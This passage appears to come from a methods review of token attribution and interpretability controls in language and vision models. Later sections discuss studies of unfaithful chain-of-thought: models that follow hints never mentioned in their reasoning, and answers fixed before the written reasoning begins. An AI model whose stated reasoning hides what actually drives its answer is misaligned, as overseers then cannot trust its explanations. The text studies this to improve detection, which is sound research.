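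$$\mathbb{E}\,|s_j| = \sigma \sqrt{2/\pi}\; \lVert x_j \rVert$$

where $\lVert x_j \rVert$ is the length of the token's embedding. Tokens with longer embeddings would therefore get more attribution mass, even though the gradients contain no information.

Mamie and van den Bergh's random-weight condition for film profiles was a test of this kind. Such a test can reject a method, but passing it shows only that the scores depend on the model's weights. For example, a model can learn to give commas a large role in every text. Scores that reflect this would change when the weights are randomized, but would still give no information about a hint's message.

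### Scores when there is nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured which tokens attribution methods score highest when the labels are random. They trained two classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on artificial sequences of 20 tokens. One data set contained only full stops and commas, another contained different punctuation marks in random order, and a third mixed "table", "the" and full stops. They trained each classifier ten times from different random starting points. For each of six attribution methods, they recorded the highest-scoring token in each of 1,000 test sequences.

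The classifiers performed at chance level, as they should. Without any preference, a method would choose every position and every type of token equally often. Kamp and colleagues measure the departure from this even distribution $U$ with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If $P$ is the observed distribution and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $U$, the distance is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, U) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k U_k \log_2 \frac{U_k}{M_k}}$$

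The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The table gives some of the distances, calculated after pooling the ten training runs. Integrated gradients here includes the multiplication by the input.

| Data and classifier | Position: plain gradient | Position: integrated gradients | Token type: plain gradient | Token type: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
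| Full stops and commas, BERT | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Full stops and commas, ModernBERT | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Different punctuation marks, BERT | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Different punctuation marks, ModernBERT | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

These distances are easier to interpret as frequencies. A method that chose one of the 20 positions about three quarters of the time, and the other 19 equally often, would have a distance of 0.66. A method with no preference would choose each position 5% of the time. The distance of 0.11 for token type corresponds to choosing one of the two punctuation marks a little over 60% of the time instead of 50%.

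Plain gradients on ModernBERT were strongly biased toward certain positions in one data set and toward certain punctuation marks in the other. A researcher therefore can't measure a method's biases once and apply the same correction everywhere. The biases also changed between training runs of the same classifier. The average distance between two runs' position distributions was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, more than chance variation in the counts would produce.

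Kamp and colleagues trace these preferences mainly to the attribution methods. Some of the preferences must come from the methods, since different methods gave different results for the same classifier. But a classifier trained on random labels can still respond to particular tokens. If its output happens to depend on the first token, a method that highlights this token describes the classifier correctly. Whether the preference comes from the method or the classifier, the scores are concentrated on certain tokens even though no token carries information about the label.

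They also found that the method that differed most from the others was the furthest from an even distribution in all six comparisons for position and four of six for token type. They suggest that unusual explanations are more likely to be biased. However, this pattern is partly built in, because when most methods are close to even, the one furthest from even will also be the furthest from the rest. The unusual method could also be the best one if most of the others share a bias.

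A second experiment used real sentences, some of which described a cause with words such as "because" or "depends on". Each input consisted of three sentences that were either all causal or all non-causal, and every set of three appeared in all six possible orders. This is a good control for position because a method that always picks the same sentence, wherever it appears, will pick each position in exactly two of the six orders. Both classifiers were almost perfect, yet the highest-scoring token in BERT was somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal inputs.

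In non-causal inputs, the methods also highlighted more function words (such as "the") and punctuation. Kamp and colleagues give no figure for this, but one would expect it from a ranking. Suppose "because" scores 8, a full stop scores 1 and all other words together score 1. The full stop then has 10% of the total. In a similar sentence without "because", the full stop still scores 1 but has 50% of the total and may rank first.

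When a researcher compares a prompt that contains a hint with one that doesn't, punctuation may have a larger share of the mass in the second prompt only because the total no longer includes the hint's letter. Placing the hint and its control sentence in the same prompt avoids this, because their shares then have the same denominator.

### The right facts and the wrong answer

A logic puzzle provides a known region in a more realistic task. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) studied a small diffusion language model. This kind of model starts from a masked answer and fills it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They adapted integrated gradients to produce scores for a chosen layer and step.

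The puzzles use made-up words. For example, a prompt might contain the facts that Bob is a yerpus, that every yerpus is a zumpus and that every zumpus is a shumpus, along with irrelevant facts about other made-up categories. The question is whether Bob is a shumpus or a lempus. The three facts that lead from Bob to "shumpus" form the gold path, which is the region known to matter.

For each prompt token $i$, Aswal and Hudelot took its score for the correct answer sentence minus its score for the same sentence with the wrong option. They call this difference $d_i$ and define path precision as the gold path's share of the positive differences:

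$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{gold path}} \max(d_i, 0)}{\sum_{i \in \text{all facts}} \max(d_i, 0)}$$

They then subtracted the gold path's share of the fact tokens from its share of the positive support. When the model answered correctly, the difference averaged +0.150. At that average, a gold path with 20% of the fact tokens would receive 35% of the positive support, a raw enrichment of 1.75.

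As a control, they repeated the calculation after replacing the gold path with randomly chosen facts, matched to its size. This random-edge null, named after the links in the puzzle's graph, had a mean of −0.020 and a 95th percentile of +0.075. The gold path's +0.150 is well above what random facts produce, so the support is concentrated on that path.

Yet the result was almost the same, +0.138, when the model chose the wrong option. Locating the right facts may still be necessary for a correct answer, but it cannot explain why some answers are correct and others aren't. Precision separated successes from failures with an AUROC of only 0.524 (p = 0.53). With 286 successes and 69 failures, the 95% interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.60, so a small difference remains possible. The comparison also leaves out 145 of the 500 puzzles, in which the model named the wrong subject or neither of the two options.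 Those answers might have shown more support for irrelevant facts.

Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model finds the right facts even when it fails, and that its errors come from how it uses them. Name repetition may be a simpler explanation for the scores. The two sentences being compared differ only in the name of the option, and the last fact on the gold path contains the correct option's name. If repeating a name makes it more likely in the answer, this fact will have a positive difference whether or not the model follows the path. This would happen in failures too, because the measure, as defined, always compares the correct option with the wrong one. It would also fit their finding that support rises along the path and is highest at its final fact.

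The random-edge null doesn't test this, because a random fact usually doesn't contain the correct option's name. A better control would be a fact that names the correct option but is not on the path from Bob. If the gold path's final fact received no more support than this control, the repeated name would be enough to explain that support.

Similarly, in hint experiments, if a hint is equally enriched in runs where the model follows it and runs where it does not, the enrichment does not explain why the model followed it.

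### An edge detector that finds the answer

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, report a counterpart to the 2018 edge detector. They gave two models photographs and questions about text in them, such as words on a sign. They divided each photograph into 16 patches and used text-recognition data to identify which patches contained the answer. To measure how much a model used a patch, they blocked its access to the patch's internal values and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer.

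They also scored each patch by its edges, which requires neither the question nor the model. The AUROC in the table measures how well each score separates patches that contain the answer from the others. The correlations, computed within each photograph, are between a patch's score and the effect of blocking it.

| Score | AUROC, Gemma-4-12B | AUROC, InternVL3.5-8B | Correlation, Gemma | Correlation, InternVL |
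|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of blocking the patch | 0.723 | 0.714 | – | – |
| Attention from the question | 0.731 | 0.800 | +0.113 | +0.120 |
| Edges | 0.707 | 0.707 | +0.005 | +0.039 |

The edge detector located the answer nearly as well as the intervention because text has many sharp edges. With a stricter rule for matching the answer to text in the photograph, the intervention's AUROC rises to 0.791 and 0.766. The paper does not state which rule was used for the 0.707, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even so, an AUROC of about 0.7 on this task is not evidence that a method measures anything about the model.

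Zhou and colleagues point out that edges do not predict the effect of blocking a patch, which shows that locating the answer is different from measuring reliance. The correlations are a weak test of this, however, because most photographs have only one answer patch and the other 15 patches dominate the correlation. If edges and blocking effects shared only a tendency to rank the answer patch highly, the correlation would be only about 0.03, which is compatible with both measured values. Attention's correlation is higher than this tendency would produce, so attention probably also contains some information about the other patches.

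Zhou and colleagues also compared attention under two different questions about the same photograph, using 34 photographs. For each question, they selected the quarter of the image tokens that received the most attention. They measured the overlap as the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either. It was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.74 for InternVL, compared with 0.14 for random selections, although the two questions had different answers in 88% of cases. Most of the attention therefore went to parts of the image that stand out whatever the question. An attribution score that finds the answer region for one question should also be tested with another question about the same input.

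### Random tokens under the same operation

Most texts have no marked answer region, so researchers often ask only whether the highlighted tokens matter more than random ones. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, do this for seven language models. They take the 20% of tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores, keep these and remove or replace the rest. They then calculate how much of the prediction survives:

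$$\mathrm{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the prediction score for the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score when only the highlighted tokens $r$ remain, and $s(\varnothing)$ the score for an empty input. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The two words therefore preserve 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%, of the prediction.

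The calculation is repeated for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that preserve less of the prediction than the highlighted tokens do. If 46 of the 50 sets preserve less, the win rate is 92%.

Basu and Chakraborty use two operations on the remaining tokens. One deletes them, and the other replaces them with passages from other texts in the data set. These are some of the win rates for attention:

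| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, logical relation between two sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, logical relation between two sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |

In the first row, the same highlighted tokens look far better than random under one operation and slightly worse under the other. Differences this large are rare. Across 21 combinations of models and tasks with short texts, the median difference was 1.7 points in favour of deletion. But a researcher who uses only one operation cannot tell whether a result is one of the exceptions.

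The operations disagree because both create unnatural inputs. Deletion can leave a fragment such as "gorgeous seductive", which is unlike most training text, and the prediction may result from the input being a fragment. Replacement keeps the text's length but adds new content. In one of the paper's examples, the added words include "slow", which could push the prediction for a film review towards negative.

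Basu and Chakraborty argue that the comparison with random tokens cancels such effects because both sets go through the same operation. That holds only if the operation affects both sets equally, which it often won't. Highlighted tokens that form a phrase stay readable when everything else is removed, unlike scattered random tokens, and the phrase could do better in the comparison for that reason alone.

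Their results with a third operation show that the problem does not always cancel out. When they replaced tokens in GPT-2's input with a marker for unknown words, the win rate for attention on short film reviews was 12.9%, compared with 59.8% when they deleted the tokens instead. They explain that this masking produces degenerate outputs. The formula may make this result look worse than it is, because it counts ties as losses. If the outputs were the same whichever tokens remained, the win rate would be zero even though the highlighted tokens did no worse than random ones.

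The same caution applies to the paper's finding that attribution was "anti-faithful", or worse than random, in 18 of 56 tests with deletion. The paper counts every win rate below 50% as anti-faithful, but a method that chose tokens at random would fall below 50% about half the time. Nine of the 18 win rates are above 45%, and only two are below 40%. The failures are clearer in four individual short reviews, where gradients in Llama-3.1-8B selected words such as "a" instead of the adjectives and lost to every random set.

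Achara and colleagues use a gentler operation in their study of a classifier's uncertainty. They set one token's embedding to zero and leave the rest of the text in place. If $D_i$ is the absolute change in uncertainty from doing this to token $i$, the advantage of the highest-ranked token $i^*$ is

$$A = D_{i^*} - \frac{1}{20} \sum_{b=1}^{20} D_{j_b}$$

where $j_1$ to $j_{20}$ are random eligible tokens. On 100 medical questions, the mean advantage was 0.038 for one model and 0.045 for the other, on an uncertainty scale from 0 to 1. Both 95% intervals exclude zero (0.024 to 0.053 and 0.030 to 0.062).

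This formula gives the size of the difference, which a win rate leaves out. If a token changes the output by 0.011 and every random token changes it by 0.010, its win rate is 100% but its advantage is only 0.001. The eligible tokens are also a better comparison group than all tokens because they must belong to the question or the options and contain a letter or digit, so the highest-ranked token can't win merely because many of the random ones are commas.

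But Achara and colleagues acknowledge that they do not match the random tokens for meaning, position or section of the prompt. Embedding length could also matter, because a longer embedding can raise a token's rank, and setting it to zero changes the input more. The rarity controls discussed earlier would help detect this effect.

### What a random token leaves uncontrolled

The weakness of a random control is easiest to see if we split a token's effect into two parts, $D = t + m$. Here $t$ is the usual effect of a token of the same type in a similar place, and $m$ is the additional effect of the content under test. If $\bar t$ is the average effect of a random token, the two comparisons measure

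$$D - \bar t = m + (t - \bar t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D - t = m$$

The random control leaves the difference $t - \bar t$ in the result, while an ideal matched control removes it.

Suppose a prompt has 100 eligible tokens. Ten are option letters with an average effect of 0.06, and the other 90 are words with an average effect of 0.01. A random token then has an average effect of 0.015. If the letter in a hint has an effect of 0.08, it exceeds the random average by 0.065 but the average option letter by only 0.02. More than two thirds of its advantage over a random token comes from being an option letter. If its effect were 0.06, it would still exceed the random average by 0.045, despite having the same effect as the average option letter.

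Using 10,000 random tokens instead of 20 would make the estimate of 0.015 more precise and narrow the interval around the difference, but the difference would still mostly reflect the type of token. More random spans would not fix the similar problem in Chang's study of reasoning traces, where the spans have the right length but can be at any distance from the point being explained.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, an advantage over a random baseline mostly disappears after adjustment. They scored each image patch by how well a separate decoder could reconstruct its pixels from the model's internal values. One theory is that easily reconstructed patches are redundant, so a model can do without them. The researchers blocked the four highest-scoring patches out of 16 and measured the fall in the correct answer's log-probability. They then repeated this after removing the part of the score that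 edges, other pixel statistics, attention and position could predict.

| Patches blocked | Gemma | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Four random patches | 1.46 | 1.79 |
| Four with the highest original score | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Four with the highest adjusted score | 1.16 | 1.54 |

With the original score, blocking the selected patches did clearly less damage than blocking random ones, which seemed to support the theory. With the adjusted score, the difference was indistinguishable from zero in both models. Most of the original advantage probably came from choosing patches that had certain textures or positions in the image, or that received little attention.

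The adjustment does not prove that the score contains nothing else, because the intervals still allow an advantage of up to 0.88 for Gemma and 1.28 for InternVL. When Zhou and colleagues blocked individual image tokens instead of whole patches, the adjusted score did beat random selection once they blocked half of the tokens or more. Attention did better than the adjusted score at every level of blocking, so the adjusted score was a real but poor guide to which tokens the model could do without.

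## Decoding and transplanting values at filler and line-break positions

Leaving punctuation and line breaks out of the ranking, as Achara and colleagues did, avoids false enrichment from these tokens. But the vector at a comma also contains information from earlier tokens, which the model may use for its answer. A rule that drops generic tokens can therefore exclude the position where the model worked out the answer.

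### Better answers after meaningless dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied this by putting filler with no content, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, between a question and the word "Answer:". The models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The table shows how often they were right with and without filler.

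| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number (the age at which Mozart died plus 93) | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| One letter of the name of a capital or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations with made-up variable names (easier for Kimi K2) | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The smallest gain, for DeepSeek V3 on atomic numbers, was the net result of changes in both directions. Counting filler turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right, and the paper's significance test implies that roughly 85 went from right to wrong.

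The same filler had no benefit when it came before the question. This is a good control because only the position of the tokens differs, and dots before the question cannot hold information about it. The kind of filler matters somewhat. On the task with one fact, accuracy was about 10 points lower when the numbers or letters used as filler were scrambled than when they were in order. The effect also isn't universal, since a third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

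Filler can help even when the model writes it. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, produced its own filler in 71% of attempts when told not to reason in words. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 39%.

### Attention to the dots

Without filler, DeepSeek V3's attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, the question received only 3% to 4% in that layer, while 10 dots received 13%. If the dots had drawn attention from all other tokens in equal proportion, the question would still have received about 13.7%. The much larger drop suggests that the answer position reads from the dots instead of the question. In the middle layers, the dots put 5% to 12% of their attention on the question, so information could pass from the question through the dots to the answer.

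With 100 dots, the filler's share was 18%, so attention per dot fell about sevenfold, from 1.3% to 0.18%. Raw enrichment would also fall. Suppose the prompt has 300 tokens besides filler, and that the question and each of five worked examples have their own filler. The dots after the question then make up 2.8% of the prompt when there are 10 and 11.1% when there are 100, so their enrichment falls from 4.7 to 1.6. The transplant experiments below had larger effects with longer filler, even though these drops might suggest that the dots matter less in the longer prompt.

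Attention can't show whether the dots carry information, because attention sinks also receive a lot of it. That requires looking at the vectors.

### Reading the values at the dots

The logit lens is a simple way to read an internal vector. It applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had to write a token at that point:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell,i})$$

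Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's usual rescaling, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. Brauer and colleagues took the number with the highest logit and checked whether it was one the task requires. When the task is to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the required numbers are 74, 6 and their sum, 80.

In DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, the first number appeared most often at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared, but the correct sum was among the top two decoded numbers in only 2% of cases, compared with 22% for correct answers. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved both facts but failed to add them. It may instead have added them incorrectly.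 If the correct sum was 80 and the model wrote 81, its late layers could well have contained 81, but this analysis only looked for 80.

The equations provide better evidence that the dots hold computed values and not just numbers copied from the prompt. Each problem gives a number $x$, from which the model must calculate a second number $y$ and then the answer. When the researchers combined the readings from all filler positions, $y$ was among the top five numbers in 95% of correctly answered problems, and $x$ in only 22%. If the filler only collected numbers from the prompt, $x$ should have been easier to find. When the researchers scored each problem against the numbers decoded from another problem, the figure for $y$ fell to 1.3%, so guessing typical values cannot explain the 95%.

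To remove words that appear at the dots in every example, the researchers subtracted each token's average probability at the same layer and position. This resembles the correction for usual attention at a position, and it can also remove too much. With ten dots, a language model judge that saw the top 50 decoded tokens named both atomic numbers 82% of the time with the correction, up from 74% without it. With counting filler, the correction made another judge do worse, because numbers common in the filler can also be the numbers the task requires.

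The judge's success rate doesn't measure how often both numbers are easy to decode. Across all filler conditions for DeepSeek V3, the two atomic numbers were the top two numbers in 35% of examples, but the judge named both in 82%. It still named both in 39% after the researchers replaced them in the list with random numbers, presumably because it could infer 92 from "uranium". This control shows that the judge sometimes generates numbers itself, although Brauer and colleagues argue that it only selects them from the list.

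### Transplanting the filler

A value can be present at a dot without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues ran the model on two prompts, a donor and a target. At the filler positions, they replaced the target's stored key and value vectors, through which later positions get information from earlier ones, with the donor's. The filler text is identical in both prompts, so any movement towards the donor's answer has to come from what the vectors contain rather than from a difference in the filler tokens.

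The task with one fact used 500 pairs of questions with the same added number but different facts. For example, the target might ask for the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76, and the donor for the atomic number of tin plus 62, which is 112. With 100 dots, the transplant moved the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the tokens the model might write next (95% intervals 81 to 108 and 8 to 13).

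Among the equations, 409 pairs had the same arithmetic but different values of $y$. In these pairs, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15.

However, the model wrote the donor's answer in only 13% of the pairs with one fact, and in 22% of those where the donor had been right and the target wrong. For the equations, the transplant changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs. The new answer was the donor's in only 6.4% of pairs and a different number in the other 28%.

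The change in rank overstates the effect on the written answer, because a token can rise from rank 96 to 11 and still have a very low probability. The dots may still matter even though the swap rate is low, because the target's question is still in the prompt and the answer position can attend to it directly.

The design also leaves open whether the transplanted dots carried the fact (50) or the finished sum (112), because both questions in a pair add 62. A donor question asking for tin plus 20 would separate these possibilities. The target's answer would move towards 112 if the dots supply the fact and towards 70 if they supply the sum.

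### Dots with a value and dots without one

A second transplant experiment compared different filler positions. Brauer and colleagues used sums of two atomic numbers with 50 dots, which gave 53 filler positions. They marked a position as containing the first number if, in at least one layer, that number was the top decoded number in more than 15% of correctly answered examples. Twelve positions qualified. They then transplanted either these 12 positions or the remaining 41, using pairs with the same second number, and repeated the procedure for the second number.

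| Number that differs | Positions transplanted | Rise in donor answer's rank | Donor's answer written |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where it was decoded | 65 places | 4.4% |
| First | Other 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 places | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where it was decoded | 49 places | 1.1% |
| Second | Other 37 | 12 places | 0.2% |

If all positions contributed equally to the first effect, these 12 would account for about 16 places, but they accounted for 65. Both groups share the same prompt, type of token and operation, and the control group has more positions, which should favour the control. These controls are a much closer match than random words from elsewhere in the prompt would be.

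The experiment still does not control for location within the filler. The 12 positions might be in a part of the filler that the answer relies on regardless of content. The result for the second number makes this less likely, because that number tends to appear at later dots. But the two groups of positions could overlap, and the paper does not report how much they do. The researchers also tried thresholds of 20% and 30%, which located the effect less well, and reported the threshold that worked best.

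The 41 other positions had a small but real effect, about a sixth of the full effect, with a 95% interval of 9 to 16 places. The paper describes such positions as carrying essentially no causal load, which is a little too strong. The logit lens only detects information that resembles an output token, so a position where it finds nothing may still hold information the model uses.

These experiments changed the vectors inside the model. Gradient times input and integrated gradients usually score the token's embedding, which for a dot is the same in every prompt. If information passes from the question through the dots to the answer, these methods may assign most of the score to the question and little to the dots. A low input score for a dot therefore doesn't rule out computation at that position.

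For a hint, reporting the generic tokens separately is better than deleting them. Researchers can then compare the line break after the hint with the line break after a matched control sentence. If the hint's line break scores higher, the model may be storing the hint's message there, but confirming this requires an intervention.

### A rhyme stored at the line break

Line breaks occur in nearly every prompt, and one model appears to use them to prepare a rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let them write the second. To rhyme, the model has to use the last word of the first line, and it could store the sound it needs at the line break.

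They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the vector at a given position. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probe did better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the result does not simply reflect a general ability to predict distant words.

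They then used activation patching. For example, they took the vector at the line break from a prompt ending in "fear", inserted it into the prompt ending in "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The words in each of the five pairs, such as "grief" and "pain", were close in meaning, so the prompts differed mainly in sound. The table gives the share of lines with the new rhyme when they replaced the vectors in all layers.

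| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B showed a substantial effect at the line break. Replacing layer 33 there produced the new rhyme in 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%), the highest rate for any single layer. Replacing the last word worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. This pattern fits the idea that the model transfers the rhyme from the word to the line break. It also weakens the possibility, which Ma and Rui leave open, that the model reads the line break only when researchers have inserted something there.

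The comma is a close control because, like the line break, it is punctuation that follows the rhyme word and could receive information about it. Gemma's tokenizer makes the comma a separate token, and replacing its vector had almost no effect. Qwen and Llama combine the comma and line break into a single token, but this can't be the whole reason for their different results, because the smaller Gemma models keep the two tokens separate and show no effect at the line break either.

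Ma and Rui ran other controls at the last word, where nobody doubts that the model has information about the rhyme, so these controls are less relevant to the line break. Inserting zeros, or a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme.

They also looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the line break. They ranked heads by their attention from the line break to the rhyme word and replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked ones. The top three had attention weights of 0.95 to 0.99, yet replacing them did almost nothing. Replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines. In a stricter version, where the replacement outputs reflected only a change at the rhyme word, the rate was 57%, or 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. Random sets of heads and a comma-control set had no effect at any size. Attention weights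 helped find the group of heads, but a high weight did not mean that a head could change the rhyme without the others.

With only five prompt pairs, the size of the effect is uncertain. At layer 33, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A separate experiment with ten rhyme groups and many more prompts supports the main result. Adding the average difference between two groups to the vector at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines in Gemma-3-27B, but had little effect in the other two large models.

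Discarding line breaks would therefore lose a real finding in Gemma-3-27B but probably little in Qwen3-32B. Researchers could not have learned of this difference from the probes, which decoded rhyme information at the line break in both models.

### Answers decoded before the reasoning

Probes can also predict a model's answer before it has written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions followed by "Let's think step by step:". They took the vector at the colon and averaged it separately over questions that the model went on to answer with yes and with no. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

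$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely a new question's vector points in this direction, the more likely a "yes" should be. The order of the answer options was random, so the direction cannot simply represent the letter A or B.

The table compares the AUROC of this prediction with two tests of how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in one test and with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer in the other. The ranges cover the five models.

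| Task | AUROC at the colon | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe seems to detect the model's own answer and not just the correct one. Gemma 2 2B was right on only 77% of the anachronism questions, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.997. The answer is therefore predictable at the colon, but this doesn't show that the colon has a special role, because the study compares layers and not positions. The last word of the question might work just as well.

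A predictable answer can still change. Anachronisms had some of the highest AUROCs, but misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. The information at the colon may determine the answer unless the written reasoning contradicts it.

To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's vectors as the model wrote. As a control, they added a random direction of the same length at right angles to $w$. Adding $w$ changed more answers than adding the random direction in every combination of model and task. The random direction often changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model had started to guess.

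This control rules out the size of the change as the only cause. It doesn't show that the effect is specific to the answer, because a random direction may not correspond to anything the model represents. A closer match would be the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" cases of an unrelated property.

The steering also does not test the colon's role, although the direction comes from the colon. Cox and colleagues changed the vectors at every token after the prompt, including those where the model writes its answer, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the choice of answer directly. Stopping the intervention before the final sentence would help distinguish this direct bias from an effect on an earlier decision.

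The paper considers two other explanations and gives evidence against each. The model sometimes invented a false premise that fitted the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. This requires fairly coherent reasoning, which counts against the explanation that steering damages the model's reasoning in general. At other times the model reasoned from true premises and then gave a conclusion that contradicted them, which counts against the explanation that steering changes the answer by changing the reasoning.

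In a random sample of 200 steered responses, a language model classified 47 as coherent arguments from false premises, 40 as having true premises but the wrong conclusion, and 108 as having both faults. General damage could explain many of the 108, so the first two patterns are possible effects of steering but not typical ones.

The gap between decoding and use is clearer in GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. The AUROC for anachronisms was above 0.9, but steering changed barely more answers than the random direction did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on their written reasoning. This form of steering may also have been too crude to work on them.

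### Decoding a hint the model did not follow

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes on three models that had received a hint favoring one answer option and never mentioned it in their reasoning. At the last token of the reasoning, the probes identified the hinted option with over 86% accuracy in Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Accuracy was also high when the final answer did not follow the hint. Decoding the hinted option from the vector at that token therefore does not show that the option determined the answer.

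For Qwen on one set of questions, decoding accuracy in layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Accuracy could be high at the start simply because the hint appeared recently, near the end of the prompt. At the end of the reasoning, the model is about to choose a letter, so letters mentioned anywhere in the prompt may become easier to decode. A control sentence that names an option without recommending it would show how much of the pattern is specific to hints.

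A different probe, applied before the reasoning began, predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted option, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. This comes closer to showing that the model uses the hint, because the probe predicts a change in behaviour and not just the content of the prompt. But the probe could also be detecting that the model is unsure of its answer, which makes a hint more likely to succeed. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on help cause the switch.

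## Keeping the form of a hint and changing its content

The closest control for a hint is the same hint with a different message. If "An expert chose C" becomes "An expert chose D", only one letter changes, and the rest of the wording, the length and the position stay the same. The shared words therefore cannot by themselves explain a difference in the answer. Both prompts also contain one extra letter, which avoids the problem that arose with attention to cued letters, where the prompt without a cue had one fewer copy of the letter.

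A hint about a mathematical concept has no single letter to swap, so researchers need several control texts to separate the effect of its form from that of its content.

### Helpful, empty and misleading hints

He, Dai and colleagues used such controls in *Beyond Direct Gains*, on 2,000 undergraduate mathematics problems. They studied scaffolds, which are texts added to a prompt to guide the model's reasoning, and compared five conditions. The examples below are invented and use a problem that asks for the determinant of a triangular matrix.

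| Condition | Added text | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | None | Accuracy on the problem alone |
| Format-only | "Concept: use the information in the problem." | The effect of adding a block of this form |
| Helpful | "Concept: the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries." | What relevant content adds to the form |
| Misleading | "Concept: a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues." | The effect of a plausible concept that does not apply |
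| Wrong-fact | "Concept: the determinant of a triangular matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries." | The effect of a false statement |

The last example differs from the helpful one by a single word, so it comes closest to swapping the letter in a hint. *CHAMP* (2024) also included relevant hints and misleading concepts with an earlier set of competition problems, and found that concepts and hints only sometimes improved performance.

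Each problem in He and colleagues' study has three randomized versions, which let the researchers distinguish an average gain from one that is stable across versions. If stable accuracy counts only problems solved in all three versions, a model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version would have a stable accuracy of 51%. A concept that helped with just one version could raise average accuracy without changing stable accuracy.

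Helpful concepts gave higher stable accuracy than the format-only text in most of the nine settings, but the average gain was only 1.22 percentage points, or about 24 problems out of 2,000. If a concept changed the result on 200 problems in one setting, 112 for the better and 88 for the worse, the gain would be 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.7. A gain of this size would therefore be weak evidence in one setting and stronger evidence across nine, although the nine settings share the same problems.

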